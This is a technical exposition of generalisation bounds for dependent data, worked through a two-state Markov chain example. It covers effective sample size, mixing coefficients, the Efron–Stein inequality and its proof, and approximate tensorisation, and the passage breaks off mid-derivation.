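# Generalisation bounds for dependent data: variance and Efron–Stein methods

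## What a generalisation bound says and where it uses independence

A generalisation bound is an inequality from statistical learning theory that limits how far a trained model's error on new data can exceed its error on the training data. Only the training error is observable, and a model that fits its training data closely may still predict badly, so some such guarantee is needed to rely on the fit. The classical bounds assume that the training examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.).

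Much real data is not independent. Electricity demand at noon resembles demand at eleven, neighbouring sentences in a text share a subject, and friends in a social network influence each other. Banerjee and Alquier (2026), in *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence*, observe that generalisation theory was developed essentially for independent observations, and that earlier bounds for dependent data require some prior knowledge of how strong the dependence is. One family of methods for such data works with the variance of a function of the whole sample. Its central tool, the Efron–Stein inequality, bounds that variance by adding up the effects of redrawing one example at a time.

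### Risk, empirical risk and the gap between them

A sample consists of n examples Z_1, …, Z_n, each usually an input together with its correct label. A model h turns inputs into predictions, and a loss ℓ(h, Z) measures how bad h's prediction is on the example Z. Classification usually uses the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Other losses reflect unequal costs. For example, Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, sets the loss at 3,000,000 Danish kroner for a missed house fire and 2,000 for a false alarm. From here on, losses lie between 0 and 1.

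The risk R(h) is the expected loss on new data, and the empirical risk R_n(h) is the average loss on the sample:

R(h) = E[ℓ(h, Z)]

R_n(h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h, Z_i)

The generalisation gap is R(h) − R_n(h). Under a typical bound, the gap is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε depends on n, δ and the richness of the set of models the learner chose from. The probability is over the draw of the sample. The risk of a fixed model is a fixed number.

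We use one small example throughout. A machine has two states, A and B, and switches state with probability 0.05 at each time step, so a run in one state lasts 20 steps on average. If the machine is equally likely to start in either state, it is equally likely to be in either state at every later step. Two models forecast its next state. The constant model always predicts A, and the persistence model predicts that the state will not change. Under the zero-one loss, the constant model has risk 0.5 and the persistence model has risk 0.05. We want to know how accurately these risks can be estimated from 100,000 successive forecasts.

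### The premises of the classical argument

The classical argument assumes that training and test data share a distribution. For a model h that does not depend on the sample, this alone makes the empirical risk equal the true risk on average, E[R_n(h)] = R(h). The calculation uses only the linearity of expectation, so it holds however dependent the examples are. Independence matters for the definition of R(h), because it makes the distribution of a new test example the same before and after the analyst sees the sample. With dependent data the two distributions differ, and the analyst must choose which one defines R(h).

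The next premise is concentration: for a fixed model, the empirical risk is close to the risk with high probability. The simplest tool here is Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any random variable X with finite variance:

P(|X − E[X]| ≥ ε) ≤ Var(X)/ε²

The previous step, which computes the variance, uses independence, but this one does not require it. The variance of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their variances, so Var(R_n(h)) = σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single loss.

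Hoeffding's inequality states that, for n independent losses between 0 and 1, the probability that their mean differs from its expectation by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). This bound falls exponentially in n, while Chebyshev's falls only as 1/n. The proof writes the exponential of a sum as a product of n factors, then replaces the expectation of that product with the product of the n expectations. This replacement relies on independence, and Seldin warns that the proof fails without it. He asks the student to construct identically distributed variables whose mean never approaches its expectation. One solution is to toss a fair coin once, record the result as 0 or 1, and copy it n times. The mean is then 0 or 1, so it differs from its expectation by 1/2 however large n becomes.

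McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's from averages to general functions of the sample. The constant c_i is the most the function can change when only example i changes. The function rarely differs from its expectation by much more than the square root of the sum of the c_i², and larger deviations become exponentially rare. The standard proof reveals the examples one by one and tracks the conditional expectation of the function. If the examples are independent, revealing example i shifts that expectation by at most c_i. Under dependence, revealing example i also changes the distribution of later examples, so the expectation can shift by more than c_i. In the two-state machine, each state contributes at most 1/n to the empirical risk of the constant model, but revealing it can shift the expected empirical risk by about 10/n because the following states will probably agree with it.

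The remaining premise is that the argument extends to a model that the learner chose by looking at the sample. Choosing the model with the lowest empirical risk favours models whose empirical risk is low by chance. In Seldin's extreme example, the learner predicts from a student's ID whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, the sample covers at most n of them, and the class of models contains every assignment of answers to IDs. The learner can therefore choose a model that fits the sample perfectly, but that model's risk is at least 1/4 because the learner can only guess the answers for students outside the sample.

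A common remedy is uniform convergence, meaning that the gap is small for every model in the class at once, including whichever one the learner picks. The union bound extends an inequality for a single model to a class of M models, because the probability that at least one of M bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This holds even for dependent events, so independence is used only in the inequality for each single model. If that inequality is Hoeffding's, then with probability at least 1 − δ every gap is at most √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)), which depends on M only through its logarithm. If only a variance bound is available, Chebyshev's inequality takes its place, and the resulting bound on the probability that some gap exceeds a fixed size is proportional to M/n.

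For infinite classes, the proof uses a "ghost" sample, an imaginary second sample of n examples. In Seldin's version, the probability that some model has a gap of at least ε is at most twice the probability that, for some model, the empirical risks on the real and ghost samples differ by at least ε/2, provided n is not too small for the given ε. The proof then pools the 2n examples and splits them at random into two halves. Even an infinite class can label 2n points in only finitely many ways, so a union bound applies again. The proof uses independence in three places. The ghost sample must be independent of the real one, because otherwise an unrepresentative real sample could make the ghost sample unrepresentative too. Hoeffding's inequality must hold on the ghost sample. Finally, the random split must leave the joint distribution of the two samples unchanged. This fails for a time series,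 because shuffling destroys the order that carries the dependence.

Uniform convergence can still hold without independence. Shalizi's annotated reading list *Statistical Learning Theory with Dependent Data* (2009) points to a theorem that Adams and Nobel published in 2010 about classes of finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a limit to how many points the class can label in every possible way. For these classes, uniform convergence holds along every ergodic process, that is, every stationary process whose averages over one long realisation converge to expectations. But the convergence may be arbitrarily slow. This suggests that independence mainly provides a rate of convergence, which a finite-sample bound requires.

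Algorithmic stability gives a bound without reference to the class of models. A learning algorithm is γ-stable if changing one training example changes the loss of the resulting model, on any test example, by at most γ. Stability gives the generalisation gap small sensitivity constants, so McDiarmid's inequality keeps the gap near its expectation. The classical proof that this expectation is small exchanges a training example for a fresh one, which leaves expected values unchanged when the data are independent. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes*, explain that this equality can fail in a dependent sample because the fresh example does not depend on its neighbours as the old one did. They restore the equality approximately by deleting the points around the exchanged example, a variant of the block method.

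### Dependence, changing distributions and shift

Discussions of "non-i.i.d. data" often conflate conditions that violate different assumptions. In the two-state machine, the examples are dependent but share one distribution. Every state is A with probability 1/2, though neighbouring states agree 95% of the time. The process is stationary, which means that any stretch of it has the same joint distribution as the same stretch shifted in time. The empirical risk of a fixed model still equals its true risk on average, but the dependence weakens its concentration around that value.

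Suppose a sensor wears out while its reading errors stay independent of one another, so that each reading has its own distribution. Hoeffding's inequality still applies, since it does not require identical distributions, but the empirical risk now concentrates around an average of n different risks. The risk on future readings may differ from that average. Mohri and Rostamizadeh note that under such drift the risk becomes a function of time, and that even defining a single generalisation error is then delicate.

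A shift between training and test data is a separate problem, because the training sample may still be i.i.d. Seldin's example is a language model that learns from The Wall Street Journal and then has to handle Twitter. The empirical risk concentrates tightly around the risk on newspaper text, which is not the risk on Twitter, and more newspaper text does not help. Deployment can itself cause a shift. If an operator reroutes traffic according to a congestion forecast, the forecast stops being true. A bound on the variance of the empirical risk deals with dependence but does not protect against a shift. Under drift, it controls only how close the empirical risk is to the average of the past risks.

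### Two targets of prediction

Even for a stationary process, "the risk" can mean two things. The stationary risk is the expected loss on an example drawn from the stationary distribution independently of the sample; Banerjee and Alquier call it the long-run risk. The next-step risk is the expected loss on the next example given everything observed so far, E[ℓ(h, Z_{n+1}) | Z_1, …, Z_n].

The constant model has a stationary risk of 0.5, but its next-step risk is 0.05 if the machine is now in A and 0.95 if it is now in B. For the persistence model, both risks equal 0.05 because the chance of a switch is the same in either state. The stationary risk matters to an operator who installs a model for years, while someone who has to forecast tomorrow's state needs the next-step risk.

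Mohri and Rostamizadeh consider the conditional version more realistic for time series, and report that all the earlier learning-theory studies they knew of had assumed test points independent of the sample. They also prove that, for a γ-stable algorithm, the next-step risk averaged over samples differs by at most bγ + β(b) from the average risk on an independent test point after training without the last b examples. Here β(b), one of the mixing coefficients defined below, measures the dependence across a time lag of b. The bound applies only to these averages. In the two-state machine, the constant model's next-step risk is either 0.05 or 0.95, depending on the past. These average to its stationary risk of 0.5, but each is 0.45 away from it, however much data there is. A precise empirical risk is therefore evidence about the stationary risk, and a further argument is needed to draw conclusions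 about the next-step risk.

### The variance of a mean of correlated losses

Fix a model, let the process be stationary, and write σ² for the variance of a single loss and ρ_k for the correlation between two losses k steps apart. The variance of the empirical risk is 1/n² times the sum of the covariances over all ordered pairs of examples. The n pairs of an example with itself contribute nσ². At each lag k there are n − k pairs of distinct examples, each of which occurs in two orders, and together they contribute 2(n − k)σ²ρ_k. Adding up and dividing by n² gives

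Var(R_n(h)) = (σ²/n) [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρ_k],

where the sum runs over k = 1, …, n − 1. With independent losses every ρ_k is zero and the classical σ²/n returns. If the correlations die out fast enough, the bracket approaches 1 + 2 Σ ρ_k as n grows, now with the sum over all lags. Fang, Cao and Skeel (2017), in *Quasi-Reliable Estimates of Effective Sample Size*, call this limit the integrated autocorrelation time.

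The effective sample size, n divided by the bracket, is the number of independent examples whose mean would have the same variance as the mean of the dependent ones. According to the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), about 20 correlated draws carry the information of one independent draw when the autocorrelation time is 20.

In the two-state machine, each step multiplies the correlation with the current state by 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.9, so the constant model's losses have ρ_k = 0.9^k. These correlations sum to 9 over k ≥ 1. At n = 100,000 the factors (1 − k/n) barely change that sum, and the bracket is very nearly 1 + 2 × 9 = 19. The average loss over 100,000 observations therefore has the same variance as the average over about 5,260 independent ones. *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (Gahtan and Bronstein, 2025) uses the same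 calculation in the form n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), for any process whose correlations are ρ^k.

The standard deviation of the constant model's empirical risk is 0.0069, but it would be 0.0016 if the data were independent. An analyst who wrongly applied Hoeffding's inequality with n = 100,000 would claim, with 95% confidence, that the empirical risk is within 0.0043 of the risk. By the normal approximation, that claim is false for more than half of all samples. Chebyshev's inequality with the correct variance gives a wide but valid margin of 0.031.

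The effective sample size depends on the loss, so a data set does not have a single effective sample size. The persistence model errs exactly when the machine switches, and switches at different times are independent. Its losses are therefore uncorrelated, and its effective sample size on the same 100,000 steps is the full 100,000. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) marks this dependence by writing the function under study as a subscript on the autocorrelation time. For reversible Markov chains, whose statistics are the same run forwards or backwards, Fang and colleagues show that the worst-case autocorrelation time over all functions of the current state is (1 + λ)/(1 − λ), where λ is the chain's second-largest eigenvalue. Here λ = 0.9, so the worst case is again 19.

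Dependence can also increase the effective sample size. If the machine switched with probability 0.95, neighbouring losses of the constant model would have correlation −0.9, errors would largely cancel, and 100,000 observations would be worth about 1.9 million independent ones. Draws without replacement from a finite list are also dependent, but the usual inequality still follows unchanged from a theorem of Hoeffding's that Seldin cites. At the other extreme, when someone tosses the coin once and copies the result, every ρ_k equals 1, the bracket equals n, and the effective sample size is 1.

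In practice, the correlations are usually unknown, and estimates of them can mislead. Fang and colleagues simulated a path through a distribution with two separate regions. The estimated effective sample size for one coordinate was far above 100 until the path first crossed between the regions, after roughly 1,000 steps, and then it dropped sharply. Also, the formula describes only the mean loss of one fixed model, and the gap of a trained model may behave differently. Gahtan and Bronstein trained convolutional networks on artificial and physiological time series. When they compared series of equal effective sample size, stronger dependence sometimes went with smaller gaps. This pattern reversed when they held the raw length equal.

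### Mixing coefficients

The older approach to dependent data describes the whole process at once. A mixing coefficient at lag k measures how dependent the future from time t + k onwards is on the past up to time t. Let F stand for an event in that future and G for an event in that past. There are three standard versions:

- α(k) is the largest possible value of |P(F and G) − P(F)P(G)|.
- β(k) is the largest change in the probability of any F that knowledge of the past produces, averaged over pasts.
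- φ(k) is the largest possible value of |P(F | G) − P(F)|, so it takes the worst past instead of the average one.

A process is α-, β- or φ-mixing if the corresponding coefficient tends to zero as k grows. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) gives the inequality 2α(k) ≤ β(k) ≤ φ(k), so α-mixing is the weakest assumption and φ-mixing the strongest. For Markov chains under standard conditions, the coefficients decay exponentially. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a bound of the form β(k) ≤ C|λ|^k, where λ is again an eigenvalue of the chain. In the two-state machine, β(k) and φ(k) both equal 0.9^k/2, and α(k) equals 0.9^k/4. The present state therefore changes the probability of any event 44 or more steps later by less than 0.005.

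Mixing coefficients control the variance of the empirical risk, because the covariance of two losses between 0 and 1 at lag k is at most α(k). For the constant model, the covariance equals α(k). For the persistence model, the bound is very loose, because the losses are uncorrelated but the machine's mixing coefficients are the same whichever model the analyst evaluates. The coefficients also range over every event in the past and the future, and Banerjee and Alquier point out that they are generally unknown, so a bound containing them cannot be evaluated directly from a single observed trajectory.

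## The Efron–Stein inequality for independent examples

The variance formula for correlated losses gives the variance of the mean loss of one fixed model. To bound the generalisation gap of a model chosen using the sample, one needs the variance of functions that are harder to analyse, such as the largest gap over a whole class of models. The Efron–Stein inequality bounds the variance of any such function when the examples are independent. The proof uses independence in a single line, which any version for dependent data has to replace.

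### Equivalent forms of the inequality

Let Y = f(Z_1, …, Z_n) be a function of the sample with finite variance. The examples are independent but may have different distributions. Write E_i[Y] and Var_i(Y) for the mean and variance of Y when example i alone is random and the other n − 1 keep their values. Both quantities still depend on those other values. The Efron–Stein inequality is

Var(Y) ≤ Σ E[Var_i(Y)],

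where the sum runs over i = 1, …, n.

Suppose a model errs on each of two examples with probability 1/2, independently, and let Y be 1 if it errs at least once and 0 otherwise. Then Y is 1 with probability 3/4, and its variance is 3/16. If the model errs on the second example, Y is 1 regardless of the first, so Var_1(Y) = 0. If it gets the second example right, Y is 1 only when it errs on the first, so Var_1(Y) = 1/4. These two cases are equally likely, so the expected value of Var_1(Y) is 1/8. The second example contributes the same amount, so the bound is 1/4, a third more than the true variance.

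The form that most textbooks print replaces an example by an independent copy. Let Z_i′ be a fresh draw from the distribution of Z_i, and let Y_i′ be the value of f after Z_i′ has taken the place of Z_i. The variance of any random variable is half the expected squared difference between two independent draws of it, so

Σ E[Var_i(Y)] = ½ Σ E[(Y − Y_i′)²].

Exchanging Z_i and Z_i′ reverses the sign of Y − Y_i′ but leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so replacements that lower the function contribute as much as those that raise it. One can therefore drop the factor ½ and count only the replacements that lower the function.

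In the deletion form, g_i is any function of the n − 1 examples other than Z_i. The mean is the constant with the smallest expected squared distance from a random variable, so E[Var_i(Y)] is at most E[(Y − g_i)²], with equality when g_i = E_i[Y]. Hence

Var(Y) ≤ Σ E[(Y − g_i)²].

A natural choice for g_i is the same statistic computed without example i. This suits learning algorithms because they accept samples of any size. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári (2019) prove an exponential version of the resulting inequality in *An Exponential Efron-Stein Inequality for L_q Stable Learning Rules*.

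### Origin in the jackknife

The inequality began as a result about the jackknife, a method from the 1940s and 1950s for judging the accuracy of a statistic from a single sample of n examples. The analyst recomputes the statistic n times, leaving out a different example each time, and adds up the squared deviations of the n results from their average. This total estimates the statistic's variance.

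In *The Jackknife Estimate of Variance*, Efron and Stein (1981) proved that this estimate tends to be too large. For a symmetric function of i.i.d. variables, one that does not depend on the order of the examples, the expected jackknife total from n examples is an upper bound on the variance of the statistic computed from n − 1 examples.

Steele's *An Efron-Stein Inequality for Nonsymmetric Statistics* (1986) removed the symmetry condition and proved the replacement form with the factor ½ for any function of n variables. According to the commentary in *Theory Efron_Stein_Inequality*, a computer-checked proof in the Archive of Formal Proofs, most textbooks mean Steele's version when they refer to the Efron–Stein inequality.

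Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart (2012), in *Concentration inequalities*, credit the modern form of the inequality to Steele and to Rhee and Talagrand, and describe the constant in the original as sub-optimal. However, Bousquet and Houdré (2019), in *Iterated Jackknives And Two-Sided Variance Inequalities*, calculate that for symmetric functions of i.i.d. variables the expected jackknife total equals the replacement bound. By this calculation, Steele made the inequality more general but did not tighten it for these functions.

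### The proof and the line that needs independence

In their proof, Boucheron and colleagues reveal the examples in order. Let M_i = E[Y | Z_1, …, Z_i] be the expected value of Y given the first i examples, so that M_0 = E[Y] and M_n = Y. The sequence M_0, …, M_n is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given the examples so far, is its current value. Its differences D_i = M_i − M_{i−1} sum to Y − E[Y].

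These differences are uncorrelated. Take i < j. Given the first i examples, D_i is a fixed number and D_j has mean zero, so E[D_i D_j] = 0. The cross terms in the square of the sum therefore vanish:

Var(Y) = Σ E[D_i²].

So far the argument works for any sample, including 100,000 successive states of the two-state machine. Independence enters in the next line:

E[ E_i[Y] | Z_1, …, Z_i ] = M_{i−1}.

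E_i[Y] averages over Z_i, so it depends only on the other n − 1 examples. If the examples are independent, the expectation of E_i[Y] given Z_1, …, Z_i is therefore the same as its expectation given Z_1, …, Z_{i−1}, which is M_{i−1}.

Subtracting this line from the definition of M_i gives

D_i = E[ Y − E_i[Y] | Z_1, …, Z_i ].

By Jensen's inequality, the square of a mean is at most the mean of the square, so

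D_i² ≤ E[ (Y − E_i[Y])² | Z_1, …, Z_i ].

Taking expectations gives E[D_i²] ≤ E[Var_i(Y)], and summing over i completes the proof. Jensen's inequality is the only step that is not an equality, so any gap between the bound and the variance comes from it.

The Efron–Stein inequality can fail without independence. If every Z_i is a copy of the same fair coin toss, coded as 0 or 1, then the other copies determine Z_i, so E_i[Y] = Y and every Var_i(Y) is zero. The right-hand side of the inequality is therefore zero, but the mean of the copies has variance 1/4.

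Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, built a library of about 30,000 lines for statistical learning theory in the proof assistant Lean 4. An AI agent wrote the formal proofs from human plans. Their proof of the Efron–Stein inequality allows each example to have its own distribution. It uses independence through the lemma that redrawing one example from its own distribution leaves the joint distribution of the sample unchanged. They later used this lemma more than 20 times. The lemma is false for the two-state machine, because redrawing one state by a fair coin toss, without regard to its neighbours, often puts a lone B in a long run of A's, a pattern the machine rarely produces.

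### A bound from the sensitivity constants

Suppose that changing example i alone can change f by at most c_i. With the other examples fixed, Y then lies in an interval of length at most c_i, and is never further than c_i/2 from its midpoint. The midpoint depends only on the other n − 1 examples, so it can serve as g_i in the deletion form. Each term of the sum is then at most c_i²/4, and

Var(Y) ≤ ¼ Σ c_i².

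Bounding each squared difference in the replacement form by c_i² gives only ½ Σ c_i², with the same constant as in Lugosi's lecture notes, *Concentration-of-measure inequalities* (2004). *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) uses the deletion form with a sensitivity β that varies with the composition of the sample, and obtains the bound (n/4) E[β²].

### The variance of the largest generalisation gap

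For a class of models with losses between 0 and 1, let G be the largest value of R(h) − R_n(h) over all models h in the class. Changing one example leaves every risk R(h) as it was and moves every empirical risk R_n(h) by at most 1/n. If all the gaps move by at most 1/n, so does the largest of them. Every c_i is therefore at most 1/n, and

Var(G) ≤ ¼ · n · (1/n²) = 1/(4n).

For n = 10,000 the standard deviation of G is at most 0.005, and by Chebyshev's inequality G lies within 0.023 of its expected value with probability at least 95%. The variance bound does not depend on the number of models in the class, which may be infinite, and it equals the largest possible variance of the empirical risk of a single model with losses in [0, 1].

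But the bound does not limit the expected value of G, which may be large. In Seldin's birthday example, suppose the sample consists of n independent random draws from the 2n students. Some model in the class is right about every student in the sample and wrong about everyone else, so G is the fraction of students whom the sample missed. For n = 10,000, G has an expected value of about 0.61 and a standard deviation of about 0.0017, so the gap is about 0.61 in nearly every sample. A generalisation bound therefore needs a separate argument that the expected value of G is small, and that argument depends on the richness of the class.

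Steele's own application is similar. Let Y be the length of the longest sequence that appears in the same order, possibly with gaps, in two records of n coin tosses each. Changing one of the 2n tosses changes Y by at most 1, so the variance of Y is at most n/2, and for n = 10,000 its standard deviation is at most 71. The expected length divided by n tends to a constant, which Boucheron and colleagues could place only between 0.75796 and 0.83763. Multiplied by n = 10,000, those limits are about 800 apart, so the inequality bounds the fluctuations far more precisely than they could locate the mean.

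For independent examples with small c_i, McDiarmid's exponential inequality is the better tool. The Efron–Stein inequality has the advantage when a worst-case change is large or unbounded but a typical one is small. Hirshberg (2025), in *Least Squares and the Efron-Stein Inequality*, treats such a case in regression with normally distributed noise ε_i. The function of interest is the maximum of

(1/n) Σ ε_i (m(X_i) − μ(X_i))

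over all models m in the class whose root-mean-square distance from the true curve μ, at the observed inputs X_i, is at most s. Normal noise is unbounded, so no finite c_i exists.

Hirshberg counts only the replacements that lower the maximum. Let m̂ be the model that attains the maximum on the original noise. After ε_i is redrawn, m̂ is still in the class, so the new maximum is at least m̂'s new value. The maximum therefore falls by at most (1/n)(m̂(X_i) − μ(X_i))(ε_i − ε_i′). Squaring these decreases, summing them and taking expectations bounds the variance by 2s²σ²(1 + 2 ln(2n))/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise. The bound depends on the class only through s, so the maximum fluctuates little if all the models being compared are close to the truth.

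### When the bound is tight and when it is loose

For a sum of independent variables, redrawing one term changes the total by the same amount whatever the other terms are. Both sides of the Efron–Stein inequality then equal the sum of the individual variances, so the inequality would fail with any constant smaller than 1 in front of the sum of conditional variances. For the mean loss of a fixed model, both sides equal the classical σ²/n.

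For other functions, the looseness depends on how strongly the examples interact. Hoeffding showed that any function with finite variance is its expected value plus terms that each involve one example, terms that each involve two, and so on, with all the terms uncorrelated. The term for example i alone is E[Y | Z_i] − E[Y]. Let V_j be the total variance of the terms that involve exactly j examples. The variance of Y is then V_1 + V_2 + … + V_n. Redrawing example i affects exactly the terms that contain it, so a term with j examples enters the Efron–Stein sum j times. Bousquet and Houdré prove accordingly that

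Σ E[Var_i(Y)] = V_1 + 2V_2 + … + nV_n.

The variance therefore lies between V_1 = Σ Var(E[Y | Z_i]), the sum of the variances of the one-variable projections, and the Efron–Stein bound. In the example with two losses, the expected value of Y given the first loss is either 1/2 or 1, and its variance is 1/16. The second loss contributes the same amount, so V_1 = 1/8. The interaction between the two losses has variance V_2 = 1/16. The variance of Y is V_1 + V_2 = 3/16, and the bound is V_1 + 2V_2 = 1/4.

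If no term involves more than d examples, the bound is at most d times the variance, so for an average over pairs of examples it is at most twice the variance. The bound is loosest for a function that consists entirely of one interaction among all the examples. For example, let Y be 1 if a model errs on an odd number of n examples and 0 otherwise, where the errors are independent and each has probability 1/2. The variance of Y is 1/4. Given any values of the other n − 1 examples, redrawing the remaining one makes Y equal to 1 with probability 1/2, so each conditional variance is also 1/4 and the bound is n/4.

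The full decomposition is often hard to compute, but Maurer (2022), in *Exponential finite sample bounds for incomplete U-statistics*, gives a simpler limit on the overshoot. It depends on how much the change in f from redrawing example i would differ if example k had also been redrawn. The Efron–Stein bound exceeds V_1 by at most a quarter of the expected square of this difference, summed over all ordered pairs of distinct examples. If f is a sum of terms that each depend on one example, these differences are all zero and the upper and lower bounds coincide.

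Deslandes and Houdré (2024), in *Variance Bounds*, describe the same slack without the decomposition. They write the variance as B_1 + … + B_n, where no term is larger than the one before it. B_k is half the expected product of two changes in f. The first comes from redrawing a random example in the original sample, and the second comes from making the same redraw after k − 1 other examples have been redrawn. The Efron–Stein bound is nB_1 and the lower bound V_1 is nB_n, so the Efron–Stein bound is nearly exact when an example's effect barely depends on the rest of the sample. In the example with two losses, B_1 = 1/8 and B_2 = 1/16.

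Bin packing is an example from Boucheron and colleagues' book. Y is the smallest number of bins of capacity 1 that can hold n items of random size between 0 and 1. Changing one item changes Y by at most 1, so the variance is at most n/4. If each item has size 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, Y is the number of items of size 1, and its variance is exactly n/4. The constant 1/4 in the corollary is therefore the best possible.

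The other problem concerns Y, the length of the longest increasing subsequence of n independent uniform random numbers. Deleting a number reduces Y by at most 1, and only if the number belongs to every longest increasing subsequence. The squared changes therefore add up to at most Y, and the deletion form of the inequality gives Var(Y) ≤ E[Y], which is about 2√n. The true variance is only of order n^(1/3). For a million numbers, the bound on the standard deviation is about 45, while the true value is of order 10. The same argument applies to the VC dimension of a class of models measured on the sample alone, so its variance is also at most its expected value.

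### Replacements that depend on the original example

In the replacement form, Z_i′ is independent of Z_i. Baslingker and Virág (2026), in *The Efron-Stein inequality for identically distributed pairs*, a note of May 2026, investigate how far one can relax this. They allow Z_i and Z_i′ to depend on each other, but keep the n pairs (Z_i, Z_i′) independent of one another. Let Z be the original sample and Z′ the sample after replacement of every example. Their theorem is that

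E[(f(Z) − f(Z′))²] ≤ Σ E[(Y − Y_i′)²]

whenever each pair is exchangeable, meaning that (Z_i, Z_i′) and (Z_i′, Z_i) have the same joint distribution. With independent replacements, the left side is 2 Var(Y) and the theorem reduces to the ordinary Efron–Stein inequality. In general, the left side is the expected squared effect of replacing the whole sample. For instance, a data owner might keep each record with probability 0.9 and otherwise substitute a fresh draw. The old and new records then depend on each other but are exchangeable, so the theorem bounds the effect of the whole update by the effects of updating single records.

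For the proof, Baslingker and Virág reveal the two members of each pair but not which of them is the original. The only remaining randomness is n fair random signs, one for each pair, so f becomes a function of these signs. Every such function is a weighted sum of products of signs. Replacing the whole sample flips all the signs, which changes only the products with an odd number of factors. A product of j signs changes under j of the n single replacements. An odd j is at least 1, so the effects of the single replacements add up to at least the effect of the full replacement.

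The inequality can fail when Z_i and Z_i′ have the same distribution but are not exchangeable. In their counterexample, each Z_i is a uniformly random angle, Z_i′ is the same angle turned forward by a small amount 2ε, and f is the sine of the sum of the angles. Both angles are uniform, but the pair is not exchangeable because the turn always goes the same way. In mean square, replacing one angle changes f by 2 sin²(ε), and replacing all n changes it by 2 sin²(nε). As ε shrinks, the ratio of the left side of the inequality to the right side approaches n, the largest possible ratio for any function and any replacements. With 100 angles and ε = 0.001, the ratio is 99.7. If the turns were equally likely to go either way, each pair would be exchangeable and the inequality would hold.

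If the two members of each pair have the same distribution and Z_i takes at most k_i values, a weaker inequality holds, with an extra factor of at most half the largest k_i, however many examples there are. For binary examples the factor is 1, because identically distributed pairs with two values are exchangeable. If the members of a pair have different distributions, the ratio can again reach n, even with three values.

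The theorem therefore allows an example and its own replacement to be dependent, but it still requires the pairs to be independent of one another, which makes Z_1, …, Z_n independent. Successive states of the two-state machine are dependent, so the theorem does not apply to them, whatever replacements one chooses.

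## Efron–Stein when the examples depend on each other

Suppose all n examples are copies of one variable with variance σ². Their sum is n times that variable, so its variance is n²σ². The two forms of the Efron–Stein sum are equal for independent examples, but they differ here. Replacing each copy in turn by an independent draw gives nσ², which is too small by a factor of n. The conditional form, which redraws each copy given the others, gives zero, as it did for the copied coin toss.

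Putting a larger constant in front of the replacement form is not enough to make it bound the variance. If the function is the median of three or more copies instead of their sum, its variance is σ², but replacing a single copy leaves the median unchanged, so the replacement form is also zero. This form evaluates the function on samples that the distribution never produces, here samples in which one copy differs from the others, and the function's values there do not affect its variance. Conditional redraws produce only possible samples, so the extension to dependent data starts from the conditional form.

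### Approximate tensorisation of variance

A distribution of (Z_1, …, Z_n) satisfies approximate tensorisation of variance with constant C if

Var(f) ≤ C Σ E[Var_i(f)]

for every function f of the sample with finite variance. Var_i(f) is now the variance of f when example i alone is redrawn from its conditional distribution given the other n − 1. Independent examples satisfy the inequality with C = 1. No distribution allows a smaller C, because for a function of Z_1 alone the sum on the right is an average conditional variance, which cannot exceed the full variance.

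The constant carries the earlier results over directly. For a function with sensitivity constants c_i,

Var(f) ≤ (C/4) Σ c_i².

The largest generalisation gap over a class of models with losses in [0, 1] therefore has variance at most C/(4n), again whatever the size of the class. For a fixed model whose loss on a single example has variance σ², the empirical risk has variance at most Cσ²/n, so the effective sample size is at least n/C.

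*Approximate Tensorization of Entropy at High Temperature* (Caputo, Menz and Tetali, 2014) shows that a finite C exists whenever the distribution arises from independent variables through a bounded interaction. But its general constant is exponential in the total strength of the interaction, which usually grows with the number of examples, n. A useful bound needs a C that stays moderate as n grows.

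### Glauber dynamics and the spectral gap

Glauber dynamics is a random process whose states are whole samples. Each step picks one of the n examples uniformly at random and redraws it from its conditional distribution given the others. If the starting sample follows the joint distribution of the examples, so does every later one. In machine learning, this process is called the Gibbs sampler.

Let Pf be the expected value of f after one step, as a function of the current sample. A step redraws example i with probability 1/n, so Pf = (1/n) Σ E_i[f], and

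E[f(f − Pf)] = (1/n) Σ E[f(f − E_i[f])] = (1/n) Σ E[Var_i(f)].

The operator P has real eigenvalues. The largest is 1, which belongs to the constant functions. The spectral gap γ is the distance from 1 to the next eigenvalue λ_2, and it is also the largest number for which γ Var(f) ≤ E[f(f − Pf)] holds for every f. Substituting the calculation above gives

Var(f) ≤ (1/(γn)) Σ E[Var_i(f)].

So approximate tensorisation holds with constant C exactly when the spectral gap of Glauber dynamics is at least 1/(Cn). Chen, Štefankovič and Vigoda (2026), in *Spectral Independence and Local-to-Global Techniques for Optimal Mixing of Markov Chains*, state this equivalence and stress that approximate tensorisation is a property of the distribution alone. The steps of Glauber dynamics are unrelated to the time order of the data, and using the inequality does not require running them.

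The inverse gap 1/γ, called the relaxation time, measures how many steps the process takes before its state is nearly uncorrelated with its starting point. C is the relaxation time in sweeps of n steps, and it equals 1 for independent examples.

The equivalence is useful because Glauber dynamics is a standard sampling algorithm, and probabilists have studied its speed for decades. Many of their results concern the mixing time t(ε), the number of steps after which the process, from any start, is within total variation distance ε of its target. (The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event.) Jain, Pham and Vuong (2021), in *Spectral independence, coupling with the stationary distribution, and the spectral gap*, recall the relation

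t(ε) ≥ (1/γ − 1) ln(1/(2ε)).

Suppose a theorem bounds t(ε) by Kn ln(n/ε) for every ε. Dividing by ln(1/(2ε)) and letting ε tend to zero gives 1/γ ≤ 1 + Kn, so C is at most K + 1/n.

### Two correlated variables

The smallest case can be solved completely. Let X_1 and X_2 each be +1 or −1 with probability 1/2, with correlation ρ ≥ 0. Their sum has variance 2 + 2ρ. Given X_2, the variable X_1 has mean ρX_2 and variance 1 − ρ², and the same holds with the roles exchanged, so the sum of the expected conditional variances is 2(1 − ρ²). The ratio of the two is

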